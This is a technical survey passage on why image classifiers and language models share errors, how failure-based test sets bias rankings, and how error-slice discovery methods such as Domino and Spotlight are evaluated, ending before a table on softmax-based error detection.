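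Networks can also make the same errors when they were trained on different images. Meding and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of ImageNet, and these were about as consistent with each other as the other variants were. However, both halves came from the same source and were labeled by the same process. If ImageNet's photographs mostly show a fish in someone's hands, both networks can learn to rely on the hands.

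Another experiment gives weaker support than it seems to. Meding and colleagues removed the images that every network got right or every network got wrong, then measured consistency on the rest. Consistency fell sharply, often to near zero. They conclude that the removed images had hidden real differences between the models. They argue that removing these images doesn't guarantee such a fall, because two models could still agree on the remaining images.

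That is possible, but removing only images on which the models agree must raise their rate of disagreement. A typical pair of ResNet-18 variants disagrees on 13% of all images, which becomes 34% of the images that remain. Accuracy on the remaining images is about 56%, so the removal alone is enough to lower $\kappa$ from 0.7 to about 0.3. A fairer test would use one group of models to identify the extreme images and a different group to measure consistency on the rest.

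The images themselves provide clues about their difficulty. Meding and colleagues showed nine people pairs of images, one that every network had classified correctly and one that every network had got wrong. The participants picked the harder image 81% of the time on average, and the lowest individual score was 72%. This task was easier than predicting errors in general, because the pairs left out images that only some of the networks got wrong.

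In a further experiment, eight people described 300 images. Average accuracy was 64% on images with a clear main category and 37% on those without one. It was 61% when the object appeared in a normal way and 34% when its position, size or viewpoint was very unusual. No single property explained which images every network misclassified.

Incorrect and incomplete labels also contribute to the shared errors. Meding and colleagues found that removing suspected label errors changed the share of universally misclassified images only slightly, but they relied on confident learning, which misses many label problems. Volkov and colleagues later found far more by relabelling. The networks probably gave a valid answer for some of the 14.3%.

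For ordinary photographs, most of the overlap in errors probably comes from the images and their labels, not from the details of training. It is less clear how much comes from habits that all models learn from ImageNet. Including CLIP among the eleven models doesn't settle this, because the rule allowed one exception per image, and CLIP could have been that exception every time. The near-zero consistency between networks and people on altered images suggests that learned habits matter more outside the training distribution. In the hospital example, one could compare a classifier from the original three hospitals with one trained elsewhere. If both fail on the same blurred patches, the patches are probably hard. Errors that only the first classifier makes would suggest a problem with its training data.

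### Test sets built from failures

People often build new test sets from inputs that a model got wrong. ImageNet-A, from 2019, contains 7,500 photographs that a ResNet-50 network misclassified. ImageNet-Hard, from 2023, contains about 11,000 images taken from existing test sets. A CLIP model misclassified these images even when the researchers zoomed in on different parts of the picture.

ObjectNet, also from 2019, serves a similar purpose. It consists of photographs that people were asked to take of household objects from unusual angles, in unusual positions and against unusual backgrounds. Accuracy was 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet. This drop is easier to interpret because the photographs weren't chosen based on any model's errors.

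A test set built from one model's errors puts that model at a disadvantage. Suppose models A, B and C are each 80% accurate, and someone builds a test set from the 200 inputs that A got wrong. A scores 0% on it, and B scores 25% because it got 50 of them right. C, whose errors are independent of A's, would score 80%. Since the models are equally accurate on the original inputs, these scores measure how much each model's errors overlap with A's. ImageNet-Hard had a similar effect, reporting an accuracy of about 2% for CLIP and about 15% for an ordinary ResNet-50.

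Scores on such sets also tend to start low and rise with newer models. CoCa, a Google model from 2022, scored about 90% on ImageNet-A and 83% on ObjectNet. The best model in the original ImageNet-Hard tests scored 39% in 2023, and current models are likely to do better. An image that one network misclassified in 2019 was often difficult only for networks of that kind.

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions for language models, used the same kind of filter. According to The Decoder's *Frontier models fail hard at "Humanity's Last Exam"*, leading models attempted 70,000 questions, and the 13,000 that proved too difficult went on to further review. The best models then failed about 90% of the finished exam. Models had scored above 90% on other tests, and the University of Sydney (2026) attributes the contrast to this filter. The first scores were therefore poor evidence of how well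 models answered expert questions in general, though later models' progress on the same questions is still informative.

A failure set is most useful for investigating the causes of errors. Researchers who also use it to rank models should select the inputs using several different models, leave those models out of the ranking, and report accuracy on an unfiltered sample as well. They should also check the labels, because selecting inputs that models get wrong raises the share of mislabeled ones.

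### Shared errors among language models

A language model that answers multiple-choice questions is in effect a classifier whose labels are the options. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard and 349 on another. They looked at questions that both models in a pair got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong option:

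| Leaderboard | Same wrong option | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|
| HELM (71 models) | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face (349 models) | 42% | 13% |

Models can easily agree more often than random choice would predict, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. More surprisingly, accurate models agreed on wrong options more often than weak ones did, even when they came from different companies. On HELM, agreement was only about 2 percentage points higher when two models shared a developer, but about 5 points higher when one model's accuracy rose by one standard deviation. Goel and colleagues likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable.

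Wrong answer keys could explain part of this trend. If the key is wrong and two good models both choose the truly correct option, the comparison counts this as a shared error. Such cases make up a growing share of a model's apparent errors as it improves. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) found label errors throughout popular language-model benchmarks, enough to obscure the models' real failures. Repeating the comparison on questions with carefully checked answers would show how much of the trend remains.

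Shared errors limit the benefit of asking several models. If fifteen models were each right 75% of the time and their errors were independent, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the 90.5% achieved by the best single model. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but that figure overstates what the models know, because with fifteen models at least one will often guess correctly.

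Shared errors also affect the use of one model to check another. Goel and colleagues had Qwen2.5-72B judge other models' written answers without an answer key. It marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). Across nine judges, models that resembled the judge got higher marks even after adjusting for accuracy.

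Choosing a checker from another developer is a common remedy. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, explain why it may achieve little. If two models have error rates $e_1$ and $e_2$ and their errors have correlation $\rho$, the probability that both are wrong is

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = e_1 e_2 + \rho\sqrt{e_1(1-e_1)\,e_2(1-e_2)}$$

A and B both have error rates of 20%, so the correlation between their errors equals $\kappa$, and the formula gives 0.04 + 0.11 = 0.15. Replacing B with a model whose errors have a correlation of only 0.5 with A's doesn't help if the new model errs 30% of the time, because the formula then gives 0.06 + 0.09 = 0.15 again.

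Gorbett and colleagues tested fifteen models on true and false statements, using a simple linear classifier to read each verdict from the model's internal activations. Pairing models from different families reduced the correlation between them from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. When the linear classifier was fitted another way, the correlation also fell, but the share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. A second model's accuracy therefore matters as well as its origin.

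They also give a way to detect some shared errors without labels. Both models are asked about two statements, exactly one of which is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both statements, they must share an error. The method misses cases where both accept only the false statement, because without labels this looks the same as both accepting only the true one. It therefore gives a minimum for the number of shared errors, and that minimum can be close to zero for models that rarely contradict themselves.

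### Failures that appear only on repetition

All these comparisons score only one answer from each model on each input. A language model may answer the same question differently on another try, and any model may fail when a small detail of the input changes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark to measure both problems. The benchmark has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has one original prompt and three variants with different wording, objects or layout, according to *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026).

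The five best of eighteen models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used a stricter score, which counts a family of four prompts as passed only if the model solves all four on every repeated try. On this score the same five models averaged 85.8% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%. They reached 100% when a success on any of several tries was enough, so they could do every kind of task in the benchmark, but not reliably.

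If a model must answer four prompts correctly four times each to pass a family, it needs sixteen right answers. With 97% accuracy and randomly scattered errors, it would pass about 61% of families. The actual average is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in a minority of prompts or families that a model gets wrong repeatedly, which makes them closer to systematic errors than to random slips. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. In *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, Rojas (2026) reports that the most common kinds were misjudging a position, direction or path (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Giving models more time to reason helped much less with these errors than with errors on text.

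Humanity's First Exam also selects prompts that models got wrong, though less strictly than Humanity's Last Exam. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five models, all older than the best ones in the final test, failed at least once in four tries. Each prompt had twenty chances to produce an error, so even if every model had only a 2% chance of failing on each try, about a third of prompts would pass the filter. The set may therefore contain many prompts that are barely harder than average, and its scores shouldn't be read as error rates on everyday questions.

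Random variation also affects comparisons between models. Suppose two language models each fail a certain question half of the time, for the same reason. On a single try, they will both fail only a quarter of the time, and half of the time one will fail and the other succeed. Testing each question only once can therefore make a shared weakness look like a difference between the models. Testing it several times would give each model a failure rate to compare. An ordinary classifier always gives the same answer for the same image, so the equivalent is to test slightly shifted, cropped or brightened copies of each image. An image that several classifiers misclassify in most of its copies is much better evidence of a systematic error than one they misclassify in a single version.

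## Finding groups of inputs that share a cause of error

A developer can do little with one image, even if several classifiers reliably misclassify it. Finding an error slice, such as photographs taken at night, is more useful because the developer can then collect more such photographs, warn users or look for a flaw in the training data.

### A high error rate and something in common

*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) sets two requirements for a slice, or group of inputs. The classifier's error rate on the slice must be well above average, and the slice must be coherent, meaning that its members share something a person who knows the subject would recognise. Either requirement is easy to meet alone. The set of all a classifier's mistakes has an error rate of 100%, but its members may have nothing in common. X-rays taken on a Tuesday share a feature, but the classifier's error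 rate on them is probably about average.

Classifiers that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays are a well-known example. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, so a classifier can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapse. It then misses many collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. Sohoni, Dunnmon and colleagues (2020), in *No Subclass Left Behind*, point out that these cases matter most in the clinic. Nothing in the dataset reveals the problem if the labels record only whether the lung has collapsed.

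Sohoni and colleagues distinguish two reasons for a high error rate in part of a class. That part may resemble another class, or it may be so rare that training for average accuracy gives it little weight. Giving rare cases more weight in training can reduce errors on them, but it can't remove a resemblance to another class.

### Why a long search turns up false slices

Suppose a classifier errs on 8% of a large test set, and an auditor notices that it misclassified 18 of the 60 images with pen marks. The error rate in this slice is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 20% to 43%. If the auditor had suspected pen marks before seeing any results, this would be strong evidence, because a random group of 60 images would contain 18 or more errors only about once in 1.6 million draws.

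Auditors usually test many suspicions, though. *HiBug2* (Chen, Zhao and Xu, 2025) describes how quickly the number of candidate groups, or slices, grows when a program tags every image and tries combinations of tags. With 20 attributes and four possible tags for each, there are 76,080 slices defined by one, two or three attributes. Among 10,000 random groups of 60 images, about two would contain at least 14 errors, an error rate of 23% or more. High error rates arise by chance more often in smaller groups. *HiBug2* keeps slices with as few as ten images, and among 10,000 random groups of that size, about six would have an error rate of at least 50%. An auditor who looked only at the worst of these random groups would see what seemed to be serious weaknesses.

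The same problem affects significance tests. *Context-Aware Testing* (2024) gives the chance of at least one false positive among $m$ independent slices as $1-(1-\alpha)^m$, where $\alpha$ is the chance of a false positive in each test. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 100 slices, this chance is 99.4%. A stricter threshold lowers it but makes the tests miss more real slices.

The slice with 18 errors would just pass a correction for 76,080 tests, but that calculation assumes the candidate slices were listed without looking at the errors. Many algorithms instead draw a boundary around the errors themselves. *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models* (Plumb, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a classifier that is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people. An algorithm that returns only the misclassified 10% gives the false impression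 that the classifier always fails on such pictures, because the slice is coherent and its error rate is 100%.

### Testing on fresh data

The simplest remedy is to split the labelled data before the search. The auditor searches one part, writes down a rule for which inputs belong to the slice, and applies the rule to the other part. Suppose the rule "has pen marks" selects 60 fresh images, and the classifier gets 12 wrong. The error rate is 20%, with an interval from 12% to 32%. The weakness is probably real but smaller than it first appeared, which is normal, because a search for high error rates tends to find slices whose rates were high partly by chance. Five errors out of 60 would have suggested no weakness.

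The rule that defines a group must not depend on whether the classifier was right. A rule such as "looks like a sky, has no bird, and was labelled a bird by the classifier" will select only errors from any dataset, so a high error rate on fresh data would not show that the inputs share a cause of error.

Testing only the selected slices on a fresh sample reduces the number of tests, but if many slices are selected, the results still need a correction for multiple testing. *SubROC* (2025) searches one part of the data and then compares each slice's score on the other part with the scores of 1,000 random groups of the same size and class balance. Its correction remains valid when slices overlap, as they usually do. The Slice Finder tool, described in *Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018), suits interactive searches, where the number of tests isn't known in advance. It starts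 with an allowance for false discoveries. Each test uses up part of the allowance, and each discovery restores some of it.

Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, tested how well such safeguards work in a search for patterns in a language model's errors. They shuffled the errors at random, so any pattern found afterwards had to be false. With 115 questions and 41 candidate properties, their own method, which sets its threshold by comparing real properties with randomly shuffled ones, still selected at least one property in 23% of repetitions. Checking the selected properties on held-out questions cut the figure to 8.5%. With the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for multiple tests, the figures were 4.6% before the check and 1.4% after.

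Safeguards can also cause real weaknesses to be missed when data are scarce. In simulations with 115 to 160 examples, Repantis and colleagues' method confirmed a planted difference of 15 percentage points less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be 36 to 47 points for the method to confirm it 80% of the time. If an audit of a few hundred examples confirms no error-prone slice, that is therefore weak evidence that the classifier has none.

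### Domino, step by step

Images rarely come with tags for lighting, background or medical equipment, so many methods look for slices using *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent the images. Domino uses embeddings from a network such as CLIP, which places pictures and captions in the same space, so that a photograph of a bird in the sky lies close to the words "a bird in the sky".

Domino then fits a mixture model, which assumes that each example belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group has its own typical embedding, its own mix of true labels and its own mix of predictions. If $z_i$, $y_i$ and $\hat{y}_i$ are the embedding, true label and prediction for example $i$, and $S_j$ is group $j$, the fitting procedure maximises

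$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i \mid S_j)\,P(y_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}\,P(\hat{y}_i \mid S_j)^{\gamma}$$

The number $\gamma$ sets how much the labels and predictions count relative to the embedding. Suppose a bird detector answers "bird" for every picture of the sky, and half the pictures contain no bird. If all the pictures form one group, the label has probability 0.5 and the prediction has probability 1. If they form two groups, one with birds and one without, both probabilities are 1, but each picture has a 0.5 chance of belonging to its group. With $\gamma = 1$, the two arrangements fit equally well. With $\gamma = 10$, the single group scores $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.001, while the two groups still score 0.5. A high $\gamma$ therefore separates the false alarms from the correct answers even when the pictures look alike.

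Domino describes a group by averaging the embeddings of its inputs and subtracting the average embedding of the group's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the difference. The subtraction removes what the whole class has in common, so the phrase describes what sets the group apart. The phrases aren't always usable. Chen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which automatic descriptions included "a photo of skiing at sandal".

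### Other spaces and other groupings

Other methods differ in which images they group, in which space, and in how they use the errors:

| Method | What it groups | Space | How it uses errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | All labelled images | CLIP or similar embeddings | Fits labels and predictions along with embeddings |
| GEORGE | Images of one true class | The classifier's features, compressed | Mainly compares error rates after grouping |
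| Spotlight | One region at a time, across classes | The classifier's features | Looks for the highest average loss |
| PlaneSpot | Images of one true class | A two-dimensional map of the features | Adds the classifier's confidence as a third coordinate |
| MCSD | A fixed share of the images | A network of nearest neighbours in CLIP space | Looks for high loss and many links between members |

GEORGE, a method by Sohoni and colleagues, looks for these groups by clustering the classifier's own features. If two kinds of collapsed lung had the same distribution of features, the classifier would do equally well on both, because its answer depends only on the features. A gap in accuracy therefore means that the features separate the two kinds to some degree. A clustering algorithm may still miss the separation, and Sohoni and colleagues saw ordinary algorithms miss small clusters. They therefore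 split the data into more clusters than seemed necessary and discarded the spurious ones. Retraining classifiers to do well on the worst cluster reduced the error rate on the worst true subclass by 22% on average, compared with 51% when they used the true subclass labels.

Spotlight, which d'Eon, d'Eon and colleagues (2021) introduced in *The Spotlight*, does not divide up the whole dataset. It moves a centre $\mu$ through the feature space and gives each example a weight that falls with distance:

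$$k_i = \max(1 - \tau\lVert x_i - \mu\rVert^2,\ 0)$$

It then chooses $\mu$ and the width, set by $\tau$, to maximise the weighted average loss. The weights must sum to at least a minimum, usually 2% of the dataset size for images, so that it doesn't select only the example with the highest loss. To find another slice, it lowers the loss values of the examples already covered and repeats the search.

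On a face dataset, the method found profile views, young children, and faces in shadow without using labels for these features. On product reviews, it found Spanish texts, which a classifier trained on English always classified as negative. The reviews with the highest individual losses were almost all mislabelled, such as four- or five-star reviews complaining about a wasted purchase. Searching for a whole region of high loss, rather than individual high-loss inputs, can thus help separate a classifier's weaknesses from scattered label errors.

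PlaneSpot, by Plumb and colleagues, compresses the features to two dimensions because clustering is usually easier there. It ranks the clusters by error rate multiplied by number of errors, so that a tiny cluster with two errors doesn't rank first.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, object that none of these methods measures coherence directly. Their method, MCSD, links each image to its nearest neighbours and treats a slice as coherent if its members have many links to one another. If $l_i$ is the loss on image $i$, and $q_{ij}$ is 1 when image $j$ is among the nearest neighbours of image $i$ and 0 otherwise, it chooses weights $w_i$ between 0 and 1 to maximise

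$$\sum_i w_i l_i + \lambda \sum_i \sum_j w_i w_j q_{ij}$$

subject to a limit on the total weight. A larger $\lambda$ favours coherence over high loss. For a classifier of hair colour that recognised 76% of blond people, MCSD found a slice of blond men on whom its accuracy was 34%. Because the method needs only a loss, it also works for tasks such as locating pedestrians, where its slice consisted of scenes at night.

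HiBug2 first generates tags and then searches their combinations, so every slice has a description from the start. However, the search can find only slices that the tags can describe.

### Grouping mistaken concepts

Even an accurate description may not explain why the classifier failed, because it usually comes from a second model that can describe only what the images look like. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by working with *concept bottleneck models*, which are classifiers that first predict named concepts, such as "asymmetric" or "dark skin", and then predict the label from those concepts.

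CB-SLICE starts with the misclassified validation images. For each concept, it calculates the expected change in the label probabilities when that concept is set to present or absent, and it keeps the most influential concepts. It then clusters the images by the logits of these concepts, with extra terms that favor clusters whose members share both their true and their predicted concepts. It explains each cluster by naming the concepts that would do the most to move images out of it if they were changed.

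Konforti and colleagues demonstrate this on pairs of handwritten digits from 0 to 3, where the label is the sum. One slice contained pairs of 3s in which the model read the right-hand 3 as a 2 and answered 5. In another, the model read both digits correctly as 1 but failed to give the sum, 2. The researchers had coloured 90% of the pairs of 1s red, and the pairs in this slice were uncoloured. The error lay in the step from concepts to label, so the remedy would be more uncoloured pairs rather than better digit recognition.

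On four datasets with known slices, CB-SLICE had a precision-at-10 between 0.78 and 1.00, and Domino scored between 0.41 and 0.86 on the same models. Precision-at-10 is the fraction of the ten images best fitting a discovered slice that belong to the known slice. CB-SLICE may lead partly because it looks only at errors, while Domino also has to sort the correct answers. But because its clusters contain only errors, they don't show how often the classifier fails on similar images. In a dataset where landbirds usually appear on land, a slice of misclassified landbirds on water could suggest that the classifier fails on all such images, but it got about 80% of them right.

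The method requires a model built on concepts, so it can't audit an ordinary classifier directly. A developer can build a concept model on top of an existing network, but the explanations then apply to the new model, which may make different mistakes. The method also usually requires concept labels that are complete enough to describe the failures.

### Adding reports and metadata to medical images

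Hospitals often store a written report and technical details with each image, and these may record things that are hard to see in the image alone. *A Multimodal Slice Discovery Framework for Systematic Failure Detection and Explanation* (Liu, Bhatia and Fetit, 2026) extends Domino to use all three. The method converts the technical details into short sentences, embeds everything with one medical image-text model, and joins the embeddings before fitting the mixture.

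They trained chest X-ray classifiers with one of three planted faults: a misleading correlation with medical devices, a shortage of side views of enlarged hearts, or wrong labels on 30% of the frontal views that showed an abnormality. Each fault was tested by training 100 classifiers. The table gives the average precision-at-10, with the share of the planted group among all errors as a baseline:

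| Information used | Correlation | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Metadata | 0.54 | 0.91 | 0.36 |
| Image and metadata | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Report and metadata | 0.55 | 0.85 | 0.74 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.51 |
| Baseline: all errors | 0.47 | 0.30 | 0.67 |

Using everything was never the best choice. Metadata did so well on the rare view because the metadata record the view, so anyone who suspected the view could have compared error rates across views. For wrong labels, looking at all the errors would have worked about as well as using the image-only version. The scores are also optimistic, because Liu and colleagues reported whichever of up to five slices best matched the planted one, and a real auditor wouldn't know which slice that was.

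To explain a slice, the method looks for words that appear more often in the reports and metadata of the slice's errors than in those of correctly classified inputs from the same class. For the frontal views, the word was "portable". Portable machines take frontal X-rays, so a radiologist could have connected the word to the view, even though it looks irrelevant.

### Do the methods find slices that researchers planted?

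Nobody has a complete list of a real classifier's weaknesses, so most evaluations plant known ones. Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 test cases from photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. In each, they made a subclass rare, made a class correlate with an irrelevant attribute, or gave a subclass more wrong labels. Some of the classifiers were real networks trained on the altered data, and others were simulated so that errors outside the planted slice would be random.

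Domino found 36% of the planted slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, its top phrase was the slice's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of slice. Much of the improvement came from the embeddings. With real networks, CLIP's embeddings did no better than those of a large image-only network, but both beat the audited classifier's own features by nearly 15 points. The gap was much smaller for misleading correlations, probably because a classifier that relies on chest drains has to represent them in its features.

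A simple baseline that sorts examples by true label and predicted label did better than Domino's mixture model on correlation slices. When a misleading correlation causes most of the mistakes, such as the one between chest drains and collapsed lungs, the patients with a collapsed lung who are predicted normal are already mostly those without a drain, so clustering can add little. An auditor should therefore look through these groups before trying anything more complicated.

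Plumb and colleagues also wanted to count false positives, which requires knowing every weakness of a model. They generated simple pictures of coloured shapes and trained networks to say whether a square was present. They chose one to three combinations of features, such as "a square and a blue circle", and mislabelled every training image that contained one of them. They then checked that the networks failed on nearly all of those images and almost no others. They counted a weakness as found if a method's slices together covered at least 80% of its images, including only slices in which at least 80% of the images belonged to that weakness.

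They repeated the test with photographs of everyday scenes, where they lowered both thresholds to 50% and couldn't count false finds because the networks may have had other weaknesses. Barlow, in the table, is a method that uses a decision tree:

| Method | Weaknesses found, shapes | False finds, shapes | Weaknesses found, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barlow | 43% | 3% | 9% |
| Spotlight | 79% | 9% | 14% |
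| Domino | 64% | 7% | 38% |
| PlaneSpot | 88% | 2% | 48% |

The low rates of false finds probably don't carry over to real classifiers. A method is unlikely to produce a false find when a network fails completely on one kind of picture and almost never elsewhere. The rates also exclude every test in which a method found nothing. All the methods did worse when a network had more weaknesses, and many failures came from merging two weaknesses into one slice.

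The ranking of methods depends heavily on the test. PlaneSpot came first in Plumb and colleagues' comparisons, but Yu and colleagues found it the worst of four methods on 886 of the test cases from the Domino benchmark. PlaneSpot's precision-at-10 on rare slices was 18%, compared with 53% for Domino and 61% for MCSD. Each new method has performed best in its own developers' evaluation, so an auditor has good reason to run two or three.

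### Do people draw the right conclusions?

Once a slice of images has been found, someone still has to work out why the network errs on them. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) tested this step in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, using a network whose weaknesses had arisen naturally. They showed 15 computer science students sets of 20 photographs, chosen by Domino, by PlaneSpot or at random from the network's errors. For each set, the student described a group on which the network did badly, such as "broccoli on pizza".

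Johnson and colleagues then used CLIP to search for photographs that fitted the description, checked them by hand and measured the network's accuracy. They counted a description as correct if accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the object in general. They found enough matching photographs for 136 of the 180 descriptions:

| Photographs shown | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
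| Slices from Domino | 73% |
| Slices from PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Random errors | 35% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant, so the study doesn't show that PlaneSpot improves on looking at random mistakes, which led to a correct conclusion about a third of the time. Domino may have had an advantage, because CLIP both formed its slices and retrieved the photographs for checking. New photographs would have been a stricter test, because these came from the dataset that the algorithms had searched and could include the errors that had suggested the description.

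Descriptions that fitted their slice well were no more likely to be correct than descriptions in general. Among those that matched at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all descriptions based on Domino or PlaneSpot. This can happen because, as in the zebra example, a slice can contain the errors from a coherent group but leave out the inputs from that group that were classified correctly. The three students who looked at each slice also often disagreed about what they saw. All three gave the same description for only 25% of the slices, and all three gave different ones for 30%.

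### Are planted slices too easy?

Plumb and colleagues acknowledge that weaknesses created with wrong labels may differ from those that arise naturally. Researchers define planted weaknesses by attributes that are already recorded, make them large enough to test, and often plant only one. A natural weakness may be mild, lack a common name and overlap with others. PlaneSpot's discovery rate fell from 88% on shapes to 48% on photographs, despite easier thresholds, which suggests how much a simple test can overstate a method's performance.

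Tests with planted weaknesses can still show which conditions make discovery harder. Plumb and colleagues found that, in both photographs and images of shapes, weaknesses were harder to find when there were more of them or when they were more narrowly defined. These tests can also be unfairly harsh, because a real network may have natural weaknesses as well as the planted one, and a method gets no credit for reporting them. Eyuboglu and colleagues included simulated classifiers for this reason.

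A more direct reply is to build a benchmark from natural failures. In *GH-ESD*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran four object detectors and a segmentation model, which outlines objects, on about 12,000 images. Three researchers studied the errors and defined 42 groups, such as a bicycle partly hidden by a person or a dumpster that looks like a truck. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to groups. Zhang and colleagues' own method asks a language model for possible causes of failure and then tests them. Its precision-at-10 on the detection tasks was 0.73, compared with 0.63 for HiBug2.

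This benchmark addresses only part of the objection. Its slices are natural, but Zhang and colleagues replaced the models' predictions with the correct answers on every input outside them. That removes the scattered errors and unlisted weaknesses that make a real search difficult. Johnson and colleagues left those errors in place, so their study is the better guide to what an auditor should expect, although it was small and used only one network.

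### Confirming a suspected slice

An auditor who suspects a slice can test it as follows:

1. Write a description that someone else could apply without seeing the classifier's answers. "Taken at night" is better than "gloomy".
2. Gather everything that fits, including the images the classifier gets right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) presents a tool, SemSlicer, for collecting all the examples that meet a stated criterion, because classifiers that fail on a discovered slice often do well on the complete group.
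3. Collect new examples if too few remain, and have people label them without seeing the predictions. If the average error rate is 8% and the true rate in the slice is 20%, about 50 new images will usually reveal the difference. If the true rate is 12%, it takes about 400.
4. Compare the group with similar images that lack the suspected feature, such as the same streets by day.

Zhang and colleagues instead check whether errors become more frequent as images match the description more closely. This check rejected "very distant cars" because the errors followed no consistent trend. However, their main version uses the steepest slope found in any stretch of the data, which may contain as few as five examples. Because this is another search for an extreme value, noise can look like a trend. They also tried a rank correlation with a significance test, which performed about as well and is easier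 to defend.

Some suspected slices have no examples to collect. HiBug2 predicts weaknesses that the validation data don't cover by changing the tags of known slices, and Chen and colleagues report that performance drops by up to 64.6% on the predicted slices. An auditor can also use an image generator to produce rare scenes, but generated images may cause errors that real images of the same scenes wouldn't, so the comparison group has to be generated too. If a classifier with an 8% error rate on real images fails on 30% of generated night scenes and 25% of generated day scenes, most of the increase comes from the generator rather than the darkness.

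Editing real images provides the best evidence about the cause. In the pen-mark example, the auditor could erase the marks from the misclassified images and run the classifier again. As a control, the auditor could erase a similar area of plain background from other copies of the same images. If only erasing the marks corrects the answers, the marks caused the errors. If the errors remain, the cause is probably something that tends to accompany pen marks, such as the clinic that made them or the kind of lesion that doctors choose to mark.

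## Predicting mistakes on new inputs

An audit of labelled data can show where a classifier tends to fail, but a hospital also has to decide what to do with each new patch from the laboratory. Nobody has labelled the patch yet, so the hospital can either accept the classifier's answer or ask a pathologist. *Misclassification detection* bases this choice on a confidence score, a number that should be high when the answer is right and low when it is wrong. The system answers if the score reaches a threshold and abstains otherwise.

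### Maximum softmax probability as a detector

Hendrycks and Gimpel posed error detection and OOD detection together in 2016, as two related problems, and proposed MSP as a baseline for both. The classifier computes MSP anyway, so the score costs nothing extra. It detected errors far better than chance on images and text:

| Task | Error rate | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 1.7% | 0.97 |
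| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 |
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 11.9% | 0.82 |
| Topics of newsgroup posts | 7.3% | 0.89 |
| Parts of speech in newspaper text | 3.7% | 0.96 |
| Parts of speech in tweets | 12.6% | 0.89 |

For CIFAR-10, the area under the precision-recall curve for errors was 0.43, compared with 0.05 for a random score. Someone checking the least confident answers would still find that many were correct.

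MSP also separated CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes with an AUROC of 0.95. It did much worse at distinguishing newspaper text from weblogs, with an AUROC of 0.61 and an average confidence of 93% on weblog words. That is a poor result for OOD detection, but it doesn't matter for error detection if the classifier labelled most of the weblog words correctly.

### Other functions of the output probabilities

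If a classifier's probabilities were the true probabilities of each label, its chance of error on an input would be one minus its maximum softmax probability (MSP). No other score computed from the input could better rank inputs by their chance of error. Another score can therefore improve on MSP only if it corrects some error in the classifier's probabilities.

*Entropy* measures how widely the probabilities spread over the labels:

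$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The *margin* is the gap between the two highest logits or probabilities. *Gini impurity*, $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$, is the chance that two labels drawn independently from the predicted probabilities would differ. The main version of DOCTOR, a 2021 method, uses the same sum of squares, so it ranks inputs in the same order as Gini impurity.

All these scores produce the same ranking when there are two labels, but they can disagree when there are three. Suppose one patch gets the probabilities 0.52, 0.48 and 0, and another gets 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. The first has an entropy of 0.69 and the second 0.95, so the first looks more certain by entropy, as it does by Gini impurity. The second looks more certain by MSP and the margin. If the probabilities are correct, the MSP ranking is better, because the classifier has a 48% chance of error on the first patch and a 40% chance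 on the second.

Gomes, Romanelli and colleagues proposed a *learned relative uncertainty* in 2024, which gives each pair of labels its own weight:

$$U(x) = \sum_{i \neq j} d_{ij}\, p_i\, p_j$$

If every weight is 1, this score is Gini impurity. The method instead learns the weights from examples that the classifier got right and wrong. Suppose the tissue classifier often errs when it divides its probability between "tumour" and "normal", but rarely when it divides it between "normal" and "no usable tissue". The first pair then gets a larger weight, so the score can reflect this known weakness. The difficulty is the number of weights, since a classifier with a thousand labels has 499,500 pairs.

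Kalita and Singh (2026), in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, compared several scores on four standard image networks. They kept the pretrained layers fixed and trained a new final layer for each of four datasets. The table gives AUROC for detecting errors:

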